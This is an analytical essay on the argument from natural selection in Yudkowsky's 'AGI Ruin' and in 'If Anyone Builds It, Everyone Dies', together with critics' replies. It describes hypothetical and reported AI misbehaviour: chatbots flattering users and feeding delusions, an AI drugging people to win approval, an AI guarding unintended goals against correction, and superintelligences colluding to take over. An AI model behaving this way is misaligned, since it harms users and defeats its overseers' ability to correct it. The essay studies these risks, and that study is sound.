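# Natural selection as an argument in Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" and in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

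## The argument in "AGI Ruin" (2022) and its first critics

The evolution analogy compares the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems with the natural selection that produced human beings. Natural selection favoured whatever spread an organism's genes, but humans came to want many other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects that developers will similarly train an AI system towards one goal and end up with a system that has different ones. He made this argument in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work. He returned to it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president.

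Natural selection changes how common genes are. Organisms carry different versions of a gene, some versions lead their carriers to leave more descendants, and those versions make up a larger share of the next generation. The usual name for the score is inclusive genetic fitness: how well an organism's genes spread, counting the copies that relatives pass on. (Yudkowsky's essay has "inclusive reproductive fitness" for the same thing.)

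Gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a neural network, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine the network's output for a given input. A formula called the loss function scores the outputs. The algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter would improve the score, changes each one slightly in that direction, and repeats.

Natural selection and AI training are both kinds of outer optimization, a process that shapes a mind from outside. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, an essay sceptical of the comparison, uses the example of training an AI to play Pac-Man. An inner algorithm picks moves based on the pixels, while an outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. In the human case, the brain is the inner algorithm and natural selection is the outer one.

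The score depends only on what the inner algorithm does, so algorithms with different goals can score equally well. If a program is trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner, it can score perfectly by heading for the cheese or by heading for the corner. The difference shows only when somebody moves the cheese. Researchers use "inner alignment" to mean that the trained mind itself pursues the target it was trained on, and "distribution shift" to mean that the situations it meets are no longer like those in training. Yudkowsky is worried about a mind without inner alignment going through a large distribution shift.

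This argument is an analogy between two processes. Hendrycks (2023) makes a different claim in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, where he argues that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection.

### How the argument runs

*AGI Ruin* is a numbered list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success, saying he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. He argues that developers can only train a system for good behaviour while it is still too weak to be dangerous. They must then rely on that training once the system is powerful, when a failure would leave nobody alive to try again. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether good behaviour persists as the system becomes more powerful, and four of his points draw on human evolution for evidence about this.

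In point 16, Yudkowsky argues that optimizing very hard on an exact target does not produce a mind that pursues that target, and he cites humans as proof. *Thou Art Godshatter* had made the same observation years earlier, noting that nobody even had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, and that the brain does not check whether sex will lead to children before making it pleasant. People instead have hunger, lust and affection, which used to lead to descendants. Point 16 also argues from theory that a search with limited resources first finds solutions that merely do well on the target, and Yudkowsky expects those to be minds that want something else.

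In point 15, Yudkowsky expects that after a sharp gain in AI capability, many alignment problems will appear at about the same time, including ones that no earlier test revealed. He compares this to human history. Farming arrived roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff of human culture, and even farming did not immediately separate human behaviour from reproductive success. That happened later, and almost at once by evolutionary standards, as people acquired contraception and other technology unlike anything in the environment where their ancestors evolved, began to reflect on themselves far more, and were shaped more by culture. Many things that had kept human wants in line with spreading genes failed together.

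In point 21, Yudkowsky argues that competence survives the shift even though the intended goals do not, or in his words, "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." A mind with a false belief makes wrong predictions and does worse as a result, so the outer process corrects the belief. Because there is more or less one right answer to what the world is like, these corrections all push towards the same beliefs. Training does not correct goals in this way, because endlessly many goals produce good behaviour on every training case and terrible behaviour elsewhere, and training penalises none of them. Hence people could reach the Moon with brains that evolved on the savanna, while their goals stopped tracking fitness.

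In point 22, Yudkowsky adds that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a common structure behind all the complicated machinery that works, and that a search that finds this core also produces competence in new domains. He thinks alignment has no such core. "Want inclusive reproductive fitness" is about as simple as a goal can be, yet natural selection did not give human ancestors that goal.

Laid out as premises, with the support for each:

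1. Natural selection optimized human ancestors for one simple target, and human minds do not pursue it. (Human case, point 16.)
2. A limited search comes first upon minds that do well on the target while wanting something else. (Theory, point 16.)
3. In humans the gap mattered little until late, and then opened in many places at once. (Human case, point 15.)
4. Training corrects false beliefs generally, but corrects stray goals only where they hurt the training score. (Theory, with the Moon landings as illustration, point 21.)
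5. Intelligence has a simple core for a search to find, and alignment has none. (Theory, again with humans as illustration, point 22.)
6. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in these respects. (Theory, assumed throughout.)

Conclusion: a powerful AI that comes out of gradient descent will stay competent in unfamiliar situations while pursuing something other than its training target.

The argument depends heavily on premise 6. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has objected that selective breeding would be a closer comparison. In point 15, Yudkowsky himself raises the reply that gradient descent has less of an "information bottleneck" (a limit on how much an optimizer can write into a mind), but he dismisses it as rationalization.

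Even if premise 6 is granted, the human case is only one example. That is enough to refute the belief Yudkowsky attacks in point 16, that hard optimization on a target always yields a mind that wants the target, but it is weak evidence about how often things go wrong, or how badly. A commenter on a later post by Jacob Cannell, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), separated these questions well. Almost everyone agrees that a trained model may or may not want its reward. The dispute is over the probability that it fails catastrophically if nobody takes special care. The commenter put this at perhaps 50% for the kind of AI he expected, thought Soares would put it at around 90%, and considered evolution too unlike AI training to help estimate it.

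### Learning within a lifetime

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, disputes the remark in point 16 that humans are "the only case we know about". He argues that every childhood is another case. The brain's reward circuitry reinforces some behaviour and not other behaviour, and over the years this process gives each person values. Hardly anyone ends up wanting only for that circuitry to fire. People want friends, or a good name, or for their children to be all right. So here too an outer process has produced minds that do not pursue its signal, and it has done so billions of times. Turner thinks this is much better evidence than evolution, because a child learns as a neural network does, by many small updates, through reinforcement and predicting what comes next. He says that wherever childhood differs from AI training, evolution nearly always differs from it more.

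Turner also thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to expect a loss function to express the goal that the developer hopes to instil. He sees it as a chisel for shaping the AI. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, without caring about lifted paws as such. Turner would not even want an AI that valued its own reward, since such an AI would not value people.

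Much of this is consistent with premise 1. If people do not pursue their reward signal, then outer optimization has again failed to instill its own target, as Turner himself says. But he rejects the pessimistic conclusion. He considers a mismatch between signal and values normal, and thinks the useful question is which rewards produce which values in which circumstances.

But billions of childhoods aren't independent trials, because they all run on much the same reward circuitry, which natural selection built over a very long time and of which AI developers have no copy. Childhood also provides no evidence about premise 3, since no child grows up to be vastly more capable than everyone who raised it. Turner answers the claim that alignment fails to carry over by arguing that an AI that comes to care about bananas early on will steer its later training so that it keeps producing bananas. That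 may be so, but an AI that had picked up an unintended goal would have the same reason to protect it, and Turner accepts that the main difficulty is still to avoid instilling the wrong values.

How far his case can replace Yudkowsky's depends on how much of the human mind is learned. Steven Byrnes, answering a reader's question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), holds that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm that runs within a lifetime. If he is right, childhood is itself an outer process that produces general intelligence, and it meets Yudkowsky's condition in point 15 for relevant evidence. Byrnes contrasts this with a view he associates with Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which gives lifetime learning a smaller role, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that view. On that view, the genome supplies more of what people want, and evolution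 is the relevant process to examine. The disagreement is about psychology, and neither side can settle it with facts about AI.

### Whether fitness was ever a target

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, disputes the first half of premise 1. He argues that natural selection favoured particular traits, different ones at different times, and was not optimizing humans for fitness at all. Fitness, in his view, measures how strongly selection favoured those traits.

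He illustrates this with a breeder who has 100 moths and likes light ones. Version L of a gene produces light colour and version D produces dark; 36 moths are LL, 48 are LD and 16 are DD. The breeder lets all the LL moths breed, three quarters of the LD moths and half of the DD moths, and each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs. The 120 copies of L in the old generation become 5,400, so L has a fitness of 45. The 80 copies of D become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was optimizing for light moths, and it would be strange to describe this as optimizing for fitness. The two fitness values measure how much the breeder's choice favoured L. The arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing, as they did in England, where factory soot shifted the advantage from light moths to dark ones and cleaner air shifted it back.

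Sotala has some support from biology. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and finds that under each one fitness can be read as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can do without the word "fitness".

Sotala then argues that because a developer training an image classifier keeps the criterion fixed, the right comparison is with a specific trait that selection favoured, such as caring for one's children, and that this trait has persisted fairly well. In a 2022 survey he cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so 78% either had children or wanted them. He also doesn't accept that contraception broke an old link, because foragers have always limited their families, often by infanticide. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and in one study of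 the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things they wanted, and still do.

The moth example is a weak spot in his case. In the breeder's shed, the preference for light colour stays fixed and determines which moths reproduce. In sooty England, the favoured colour changed, but moths that survived and bred still left more offspring. Reproduction can therefore reasonably be called what selection was "for" in the wild, even if it can't in the shed. Infanticide is also a poor stand-in for contraception, because it comes after the full burden and danger of a pregnancy. A cheap way to avoid pregnancy is a real change in circumstances, as point 15 requires.

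A fixed loss function is also not enough to establish Sotala's hopeful conclusion, because it is fixed only over the training examples and favours every trait that scores well on them. Developers who reward an AI for caring about people will equally reward any trait that looks like caring in the cases they check.

In later discussion Sotala distinguished two readings of the argument. He accepts the weak reading, that a drive that served some purpose in one setting may stop serving it in another, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. He rejects the strong reading, that the human record shows a trained mind will by default diverge unrecognizably from its target, because it requires humans to have had a single target to diverge from. The distinction seems right, and it poses a problem for Yudkowsky. He writes in point 21 that selection optimized hominids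 "very strictly around this one thing and nothing else", which is hard to defend given the moth example.

Soares had answered this kind of objection before Sotala's post, in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He agrees that natural selection cannot want anything, but replies that this is "not exactly making the situation any better". A powerful AI might find the humans who trained it too incoherent to have clear wishes, and might not care about any wishes it did find. He also argues that loving one's children is different from maximizing fitness. Most parents would go on loving a child who somehow no longer had a genome. Almost nobody would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used the same atoms to spread their genes as much as possible, though a true fitness maximizer would readily agree.

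### Success by numbers

Cannell, a third critic, accepts that evolution has a standard and argues that humans meet it extremely well. In *Evolution Solved Alignment*, he estimates that if a typical great ape species scores 1 for the number of copies of its genes, humans score more than 10,000. The post's full title refers to the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for the moment when an AI's capabilities leap ahead and its alignment fails to keep up. Cannell thinks the evolutionary equivalent would be a species whose intelligence led it to stop reproducing and die out, and no one has found evidence of such a species. He judges success only by the score, and he considers whether individual people think about fitness a detail of the design. He also points out that condoms in some form go back at least 5,000 years and that many premodern peoples knew herbal methods of contraception. This makes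 the break in point 15 look less sudden, though below-replacement birth rates across whole rich countries are still new.

Commenters objected to the score because selection within a species favours genes that gain in relative frequency, whatever happens to the total. One imagined a gene that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, while each copy makes the entire species reproduce slightly less. That gene would spread to everyone, even if it caused the species to die out. A gene that was good for the species but slightly bad for its carriers would disappear. Measured by relative frequency, people pass up enormous opportunities to spread their genes. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre points out how few men take any interest in donating sperm.

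Cannell answered that humans do well on any reasonable measure, and that the choice of measure is therefore a quibble. *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* argues that selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist, and that humans are oddly well aligned with it. But an AI that replaced humanity and lasted would also meet that standard, so the standard is useless for telling good outcomes from bad.

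TekhneMakre has a better reply: the large population is a by-product. People built technology for their own reasons, technology gave them power, and so far that power has led to more people. To learn what humans are really aligned with, we would have to see what they do when they no longer need bodies with DNA in them, and quite a few people already hope to leave such bodies behind. Cannell fairly dismisses this as a forecast, since an argument from history can't use future events as evidence. But his own evidence is also thin. He concedes that we could hardly find ourselves in a species that had already gone extinct because of its intelligence, and the lack of cities built by dinosaurs may only mean that human-like intelligence is rare.

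Even if Cannell's scoring is right, the result depends on what he scores. He judges humanity as a whole, because a large population evens out the oddities of its members. He grants in the dialogue that the comparison breaks down if one AI suddenly takes over the world, which would be like a single medieval person taking over by magic. He gives a world taken over that way a 50 to 90% chance of still scoring reasonably well on fitness, which he calls a high probability of doom. A reader asked him about a lone superintelligence that cared about human welfare as much as a randomly chosen person cares about maximizing descendants. Cannell said he would not count that as a success in expectation.

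This is close to Soares's claim in 2022 that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. He reasoned that a powerful optimizer goes to extremes, where two goals that nearly coincide in ordinary conditions diverge widely. Cannell avoids this conclusion by expecting many AIs of comparable power, whose various departures from human interests would cancel out. Yudkowsky had considered such a world in point 34, and expected twenty superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Cannell's averaging works only if the AIs on the whole care about people at least a little, and the two sides already disagreed about whether gradient descent would make them care even that much.

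## The argument in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for general readers and present their argument from evolution mainly in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For". They answer readers' questions and discuss the biology in more detail in an online supplement.

### What the aliens would expect

The chapter starts with two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who watch the apes of the savannah about a million years ago and try to guess what the apes' descendants will want. It then applies the same exercise to food. Aliens who understood very well what selection favoured in human taste would predict that people will probably crave fat and sugar, because human bodies run on both. Very careful aliens would also think of salt, because the body has to keep its salinity steady. They would naturally guess that humans will want something like bear fat with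 honey and flakes of salt. The blogger who tried this dish for *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* (2025) points out that it fits the aliens' description even better than the ice cream that shops sell instead.

The aliens correctly predict which nutrients people will seek, but not the particular food people go on to make. In a fuller version of the post, *And it was surprisingly good*, the same blogger says that it is easier to predict what people would enjoy if they came across it than what they will mass-produce. Yudkowsky and Soares are worried about the second kind of prediction. Developers might know as much about an AI's training as the aliens know about salt and still be unable to tell what the AI would do if it controlled the future.

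Readers have disputed whether the aliens would have failed to predict ice cream. Even if they would have, a small error in predicting a dessert is harmless. The parable shows that details are hard to foresee, but the authors also need to show that getting them wrong would be fatal to humanity in nearly all cases, which they argue separately.

### Sucralose, contraception and the peacock's tail

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson lists ice cream alongside sucralose, sex with contraception, and peacocks' tails, but these examples illustrate different points.

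Sucralose illustrates how a desire can persist after it stops being useful. Selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and well-fed ancestors left more, so nutrition correlated with fitness. Sweet foods in the ancestral environment tended to be rich in energy, so sweetness correlated with nutrition, and people ended up wanting sweetness. Chemists later made sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy.

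Nobody could have spotted the problem earlier, because a drive to eat whatever supplies energy and a drive to eat whatever tastes sweet lead to the same choice between foods such as honey and leaves. Honey is about four-fifths sugar and supplies roughly 300 kilocalories per 100 grams, while leaves are hardly sweet and supply very little energy, so a creature with either drive takes the honey. Sucralose is far sweeter than sugar by weight, but AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives its energy content as zero. A creature that seeks energy ignores sucralose, while one that seeks sweetness prefers it to honey. Sweetness was a proxy, meaning that it accompanied energy during training and the creature came to want it for its own sake.

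Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of obedience. A weak AI may do as it is told, but they think it might invent "its own sucralose version of subservience" once it had the power, something that satisfies whatever drive used to produce obedience without the AI obeying anyone. AI Frontiers gives the example of an AI that learned to seek human approval and finds that it can get more by drugging people until they express happiness.

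Contraception breaks the link between sex and reproduction. Soares used it to make a point about evidence in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). He compared the theory that early humans really care about reproducing with the theory that they don't, and will invent birth control when they have the technology. On either theory, cleverer humans in the ancestral environment would have more children, so seeing them do so isn't evidence for one theory over the other. Soares thinks this also applies to the improvement in chatbots from GPT-3 to GPT-5. They would look more helpful whether developers had made them care about the right things or about odd things that overlap with the right ones in training.

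He is right about situations where the theories agree, but developers can look for situations where they don't. Each new kind of case in which a model behaves well rules out some of the odd drives it might have had, though never all of them. Soares accepts this when discussing edge cases, saying that early humans eagerly eating honeycomb might have given an observer a hint of their sweet tooth.

In the supplement, the authors discuss why an AI would want anything other than its training target, and they report an online poll about how much people want to spread their genes. In the poll, a "shady superbeing" offers, for $1, to have a million children born next year who each carry one of your chromosomes. More than 1,500 people answered, and 48.9% said no. Only 30% would accept at a price of $10,000. The authors equate the offer with having 21,739 children, dividing a million by the 46 chromosomes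 in a human cell. But a child gets only 23 chromosomes from each parent, so the figure should be about 43,000, which makes the refusals even more striking. The authors advise against taking the poll too seriously. Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are an unusual group, and some may have distrusted the superbeing.

The peacock's tail makes the bird easier for predators to see and catch. Someone who knew only that survivors pass on their traits would be unlikely to predict it. But peahens prefer showy males, so those males leave more offspring. The tail is therefore evidence that the results of selection are hard to predict, but not that selection fails to favor reproductive fitness.

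### Why selection finds proxies first

Yudkowsky and Soares explain where such wants come from in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, using squirrels as their main example. Squirrels that hid nuts were slightly more likely to survive the winter, and over time this produced squirrels with an innate compulsion to hoard. A squirrel could in principle hide nuts as part of a plan to pass on its genes, and it would probably do better that way. The authors mention studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70% of their nuts, apparently because they forgot where the nuts were. A planner would pick safer and more memorable places.

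But a plan like that requires a brain with concepts of winter, eating and mating, and the ancestors of squirrels had to survive winters before they had such a brain. A bare compulsion needs much less machinery, so it evolved first. Beavers have a similar compulsion to plug holes when they hear running water, and they ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced.

Human taste has the same kind of history. To make people want healthy food because it is healthy, selection would have needed genes for the concept of health, for knowledge of how healthy foods taste and smell, and for a connection between that knowledge and appetite. Linking taste buds to an existing reward system was far easier. People have since learned a good deal about nutrition, and the authors grant that this knowledge sometimes changes what people eat, but the cravings remain.

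This adds detail to an argument Yudkowsky made in general terms in 2022, when he wrote that a limited search first finds minds that merely do well on the target. The authors say gradient descent also takes whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour right away. They think it fairly likely that a superintelligence produced this way would pass through a squirrel-like stage and inherit messy drives from it.

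Selection couldn't use the concept of winter because no squirrel had it. A language model, however, has already read an enormous amount about human welfare when its developers start training it to be helpful, so it may have the relevant concept from the start. The authors discuss flattery when they consider whether training makes use of that concept.

### Flattery in chatbots

In training, people often rewarded chatbots for flattering them. Yudkowsky and Soares think the models ended up with a basic impulse to flatter, much as squirrels have an impulse to hoard. This usually looks like helpfulness, but it can do great harm to a user on the edge of psychosis. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* they stress that some models feed users' delusions even though, asked in the abstract, they will answer that doing so is harmful and unethical. Soares adds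 in the interview that OpenAI told ChatGPT to stop flattering users so much, and that this largely didn't work.

The authors also offer a different explanation. "Do what is genuinely helpful" and "do what makes the human say you're being helpful" fit the training data equally well. A model could therefore learn the wrong one even if it had no shallow instincts and acted only on long-term plans.

If raters rewarded flattery, the comparison with evolution is weaker, because the model learned what it was trained to do and the fault lies in the ratings. The human case was supposed to show a mind that doesn't pursue even the target that shaped it. Soares calls the line between the two cases blurry, though he leans towards the view that models pick up superficial drives for proxies. The distinction makes no difference to a user in trouble, but it matters to a developer, because better ratings might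 correct a bad signal and would do less about an instinct that merely happened to fit a good one. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow that a model that has been talking to someone for six hours may have trouble accessing what it knows, in which case it needn't have any drive to flatter.

### From complications to catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares use the word "complication" for anything that makes the link between training and the resulting wants indirect or hard to foresee. Complications alone are not enough to establish their conclusion. If all of them appeared early and had easy solutions, they write, the warning would be that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies". Their actual warning needs several more steps, and human evolution supports some of them better than others.

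| Step | Support from human evolution | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces complications | Sweet taste, contraception | Hoarding in squirrels, flattery in chatbots |
| Some are hard to see during training | Early humans reproduced successfully, whatever they wanted | Many different motives produce the same good behaviour |
| Some are hard to patch | None, since selection never examined a mind in order to repair it | Failed attempts to correct chatbots |
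| Some appear only with new options, after reflection, or when AIs build AIs | People invented contraception, and on reflection they don't wish to care more about their genes | Theory about how a mind revises its goals |
| Present methods will therefore leave some in place | None directly | The steps above |

The support for the second step is weaker than it looks, because nobody tested early humans. The book makes the general point better with the example of a robot that learns to paint a barn red. The robot might like moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours, and most likely it has some mixture of such preferences. All of them work equally well while the job is painting the barn.

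Besides flattery, Soares's example of patching is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Musk thought it too "woke", the company retrained it a little, and it began calling itself MechaHitler. This is fair evidence that developers in 2025 lacked fine control over their models. But a clumsy repair doesn't show that a careful one is impossible, and the argument requires some complications to persist even after careful repair. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms calls the evolution analogy useful in some ways but of limited value, although he works at MIRI himself. That seems about right, since the argument relies on the analogy mainly for its opening step.

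Most of the authors' theory concerns reflection. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, they consider the hope that a clever enough AI would notice its flawed goals and correct them. They answer that a mind uses its present preferences to decide which preferences to have. For example, people would rather love a few children than spend all their time in sperm or egg donor clinics, and thinking about this doesn't convince them that they ought to want the clinics.

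The book returns to the contrast Yudkowsky drew in 2022 between beliefs and goals, and applies it to the AI's own reasoning. An AI that keeps making wrong predictions about biology experiments has a reason to improve, because bad predictions get in the way of almost any goal. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall has no such reason to change its goal, because it can see that wanting giant cheesecakes leads to giant cheesecakes.

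Reflection also makes human wants harder to predict. Humans don't cleanly separate what they want for its own sake from what they want as a means. Somebody who drives to the same grocery store a hundred times may grow fond of the drive and miss it after moving away. People have also changed their minds about whether slavery matters, and some trace their whole outlook to one thought they had at about six. Klurl and Trapaucius would have to foresee both what humans wanted and how they would change it.

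The argument from self-endorsement applies to good goals as well as bad ones, so an AI that truly cared about people would have the same reason to go on caring. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this with the example of curiosity, which is a rough substitute for calculating what a piece of information is worth. Humans happen to be fond of their curiosity, but an AI that wasn't might discard it once it could do the calculation. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* they warn that progress towards humane goals "might be undone in an afternoon" in this way. Developers would therefore have to instil both good values and an attachment to them, which is harder, but if they managed it, reflection would work in their favour.

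Evolution has no parallel to AIs building other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that whatever researchers learn about today's models may stop applying when AIs modify themselves or design their successors. That knowledge might stop applying even sooner if a new algorithm replaced the current ones.

### Kindness as an accident

Evolution also comes up in a different way. Some readers take comfort that people turned out reasonably kind even though natural selection favored only the spread of genes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Human Values Are Contingent* that this kindness came from particular circumstances, which AI training doesn't repeat.

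They guess that empathy grew out of early humans' need to predict one another, for example to tell a friend from someone about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each human had a similar brain to use as a model. On their account, humans evolved a way of pretending to be somebody else that was never fully separated from their own feelings, which is why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on a toe. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a model, and it doesn't have a humanlike body. It has to learn about humans from scratch, as something unlike itself.

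Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar account of affection. In humans, friendship, romantic love and family love merged into general goodwill before we were clever enough to handle these matters by explicit reasoning. Aliens who were good at arithmetic before they lived in large groups might have evolved exact kinship instincts, valuing one relative at 50% and another at 12.5%, and strangers not at all. Cultural accidents then shaped human values further. Yudkowsky and Soares think Christian universalism played a real part in ending slavery, and they aren't sure humanity would have ended it otherwise. They would be saddened, but not shocked, to find that only 1% of alien species cared about others.

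Much of this is speculation, as they admit, and the real history of empathy is probably more complicated and may go back well before primates. But they don't need the full history to conclude that if kindness depended on some feature of human history that AI training lacks, nobody can count on it appearing again. They liken anyone who expects it in AI to someone who knows only biological arms and so expects a robot arm to need blood. They also think the optimizer itself makes kindness less likely in AI, because a small genome favours simple solutions, such as real friendship, more strongly than gradient descent does.

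There is some tension between these two uses of evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on AI training being like natural selection to argue that training won't instil its target, but on its being different to argue that kindness won't reappear. Both can be true, since two blind searches may both tend to produce proxies and still produce different ones. But a critic could fairly ask why the similarities that matter should all be discouraging. AI training also has a vast record of kind people's words and actions, which selection never had. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that a mind can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk, and can imitate friendliness without becoming friendly. This shows that imitation doesn't guarantee kindness, but not that kindness is unlikely.

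Hanson thinks the book's argument proves too much. Human descendants will also change, at least through culture, and by the same reasoning they would lose everything of value and kill anyone weaker than themselves. One commenter on his review replied that most ways of banging iron together don't make an engine, but an engineer who understands an engine's design can change it without ruining it. That reply covers deliberate changes, but nobody steered most of cultural history, which by the book's account made people kinder. The book's account of empathy offers a better reply, since human descendants would presumably inherit brains that wince at others' pain and an AI would not. Hanson's objection therefore weakens the general claim that training is a poor guide to later wants more than it weakens the specific claim about kindness.

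### What changed since 2022

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky emphasized a sudden, late break between what a mind was shaped for and what it does. In the book, he and Soares put unpredictable wants first. They describe a mature AI's preferences as "complicated, practically impossible to predict", and they give the example of ice cream before discussing any sudden collapse.

The break is less prominent in the book but hasn't disappeared. In the comments on *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, one reader notes that Sable, the book's fictional AI, considers making itself rapidly smarter but decides it can't yet, because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. Another quotes the book's supplement, where the authors write that thresholds "don't matter all that much" to their argument. Clara Collier disagrees. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review of the book, she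 withdraws her more extreme wording but still thinks the scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and the systems before it.

Without a sudden break, developers would see some of an AI's wants go wrong while it was still weak enough to correct. The book already counts flattery as one such warning. If the change were more gradual, the argument would therefore depend more on the book's claims that some complications stay hidden and that others resist repair. Human evolution offers the least support for those claims.

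## Were ice cream and sucralose unpredictable?

Critics objected to the food examples before the book came out. On the podcast *Bankless* in 2023, Yudkowsky said that humans evolved to want foods like strawberries, honey and cooked gazelle. He said that ice cream suits human taste buds better than any of the foods that shaped them, because nothing in the ancestral environment combined as much sugar, salt and fat.

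### Pope's objection and Yudkowsky's concession

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope explained the taste for ice cream as something learned within a person's lifetime. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so selection favoured brains with circuits that reward eating them. When a modern person eats ice cream, these circuits fire and make the person more inclined to eat it again. Companies can sell foods that have this effect, so they make more of them.

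On this account, people learned to eat ice cream because eating it rewarded them, so nothing went wrong with the learning. The only lesson Pope draws for AI is not to reward it for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward. But he thinks the example has little to do with the cases that should worry people, in which an AI behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards.

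A reader's summary under the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Pope's post gives a weaker version of Pope's objection. It says that the ancestral environment had no ice cream, so evolution couldn't select against wanting it, whereas developers can penalize a model for misbehaving. But Yudkowsky himself points out that ice cream was absent, and developers can't penalize a model's response to something that doesn't exist yet either. They have an advantage over evolution only if they can still correct the model when the new thing appears.

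Commenters pressed Pope on the same issue. One asked whether he was just proposing to use the true reward function. He replied that he wasn't proposing anything, only denying that the example shows a failure relevant to alignment. Another argued that once an AI is learning in the world instead of from curated training data, its developers have chosen the reward mechanism but not the individual rewards, which puts them in the same position as evolution. A third thought the AI didn't need to learn in the world, because developers could log whatever surprised it, use the log to build a better simulator, and retrain it in batches.

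Pope attributes the fault to the reward circuits rather than the learner. Those circuits respond to ice cream because selection shaped them before ice cream existed. Developers could also reward the wrong thing, and they already have if raters rewarded chatbots for flattery. But a bad reward is easier to look for than a hidden motive, because it can be observed whenever the system receives it.

Yudkowsky's replies to Pope didn't address the ice cream argument. He called the post "kinda long", corrected Pope's reading of a remark about self-improvement, and objected to Pope criticizing an improvised podcast, suggesting an item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope answered that he had already done this in an earlier post, which dealt with point 16.

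Yudkowsky did answer another commenter, who had looked up the ingredients. Ice cream is typically about 20% sugar and 10% fat. Honey is 82% sugar and animal fat is essentially all fat, so an equal mixture has 41% sugar and 50% fat. A mixture of 30% honey and 70% fat also has more salt than ice cream, roughly 0.1% against 0.08%. Early humans had honey and animals, so they could have made something richer than ice cream in every respect Yudkowsky had listed.

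He conceded the point. He thought the correction strengthened the analogy but made it harder to explain to a general audience. People prefer ice cream to richer mixtures, and they prefer it cold rather than melted. Nothing obvious about ancestral food would lead anyone to expect this. For the old version of the argument, he suggested using men scrolling through pornography on Tumblr as the example instead, since the ancestral environment had no flat images.

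The concession changed the example's purpose. On the podcast, people preferred ice cream because it was stronger than any ancestral food. In the book, they prefer it even though something stronger was available, and the lesson is that nobody could have predicted this. The book uses the commenter's honey and fat as the aliens' wrong guess. Years later, the commenter cheerfully accepted some of the blame for this, but thought Yudkowsky might have added the bear.

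### Four predictions about food

"Unpredictable" can mean several things here. An observer a million years ago could have tried to predict:

- whether people would come to want something other than what had served their ancestors' fitness
- what kind of food they would want
- which particular food would become popular
- whether eating it would reduce their fitness

Yudkowsky and Soares predict a mismatch in AI, so showing that the human mismatch was foreseeable supports their argument. They also don't need the particular food to be unpredictable, because small differences in what an AI ends up preferring would not affect whether anyone survives.

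They do need it to be hard, at least some of the time, to foresee what kind of thing a model will come to want. A developer who knew could test for it and change the training. They also need the mismatch to harm the AI's makers, since otherwise the AI would be no threat to them.

Ice cream provides less of this than its place in the chapter suggests. In a passage that Hanson quotes in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish what an AI is actually trained to do, which motives it develops, and how it fulfils those motives once it has more power. The aliens predict people's motives correctly and are wrong only about how people will satisfy them.

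Pope's approach works well for predicting what kind of food people will like, since anyone who can see which actions bring a person reward can guess what that person will come to like. But it works only once someone can try ice cream, and the aliens have to guess a million years earlier.

### Tasting the aliens' guess

In November 2025 the blogger behind *I ate bear fat, to prove a point* tested the guess. The Loop (2025), a magazine made at the Inkhaven writing residency, gives the blogger's name as Alice Liu. The book specifies raw bear fat, but Liu bought rendered fat to avoid parasites. The other ingredients were honey and flaky salt, with bread and crackers to put it all on.

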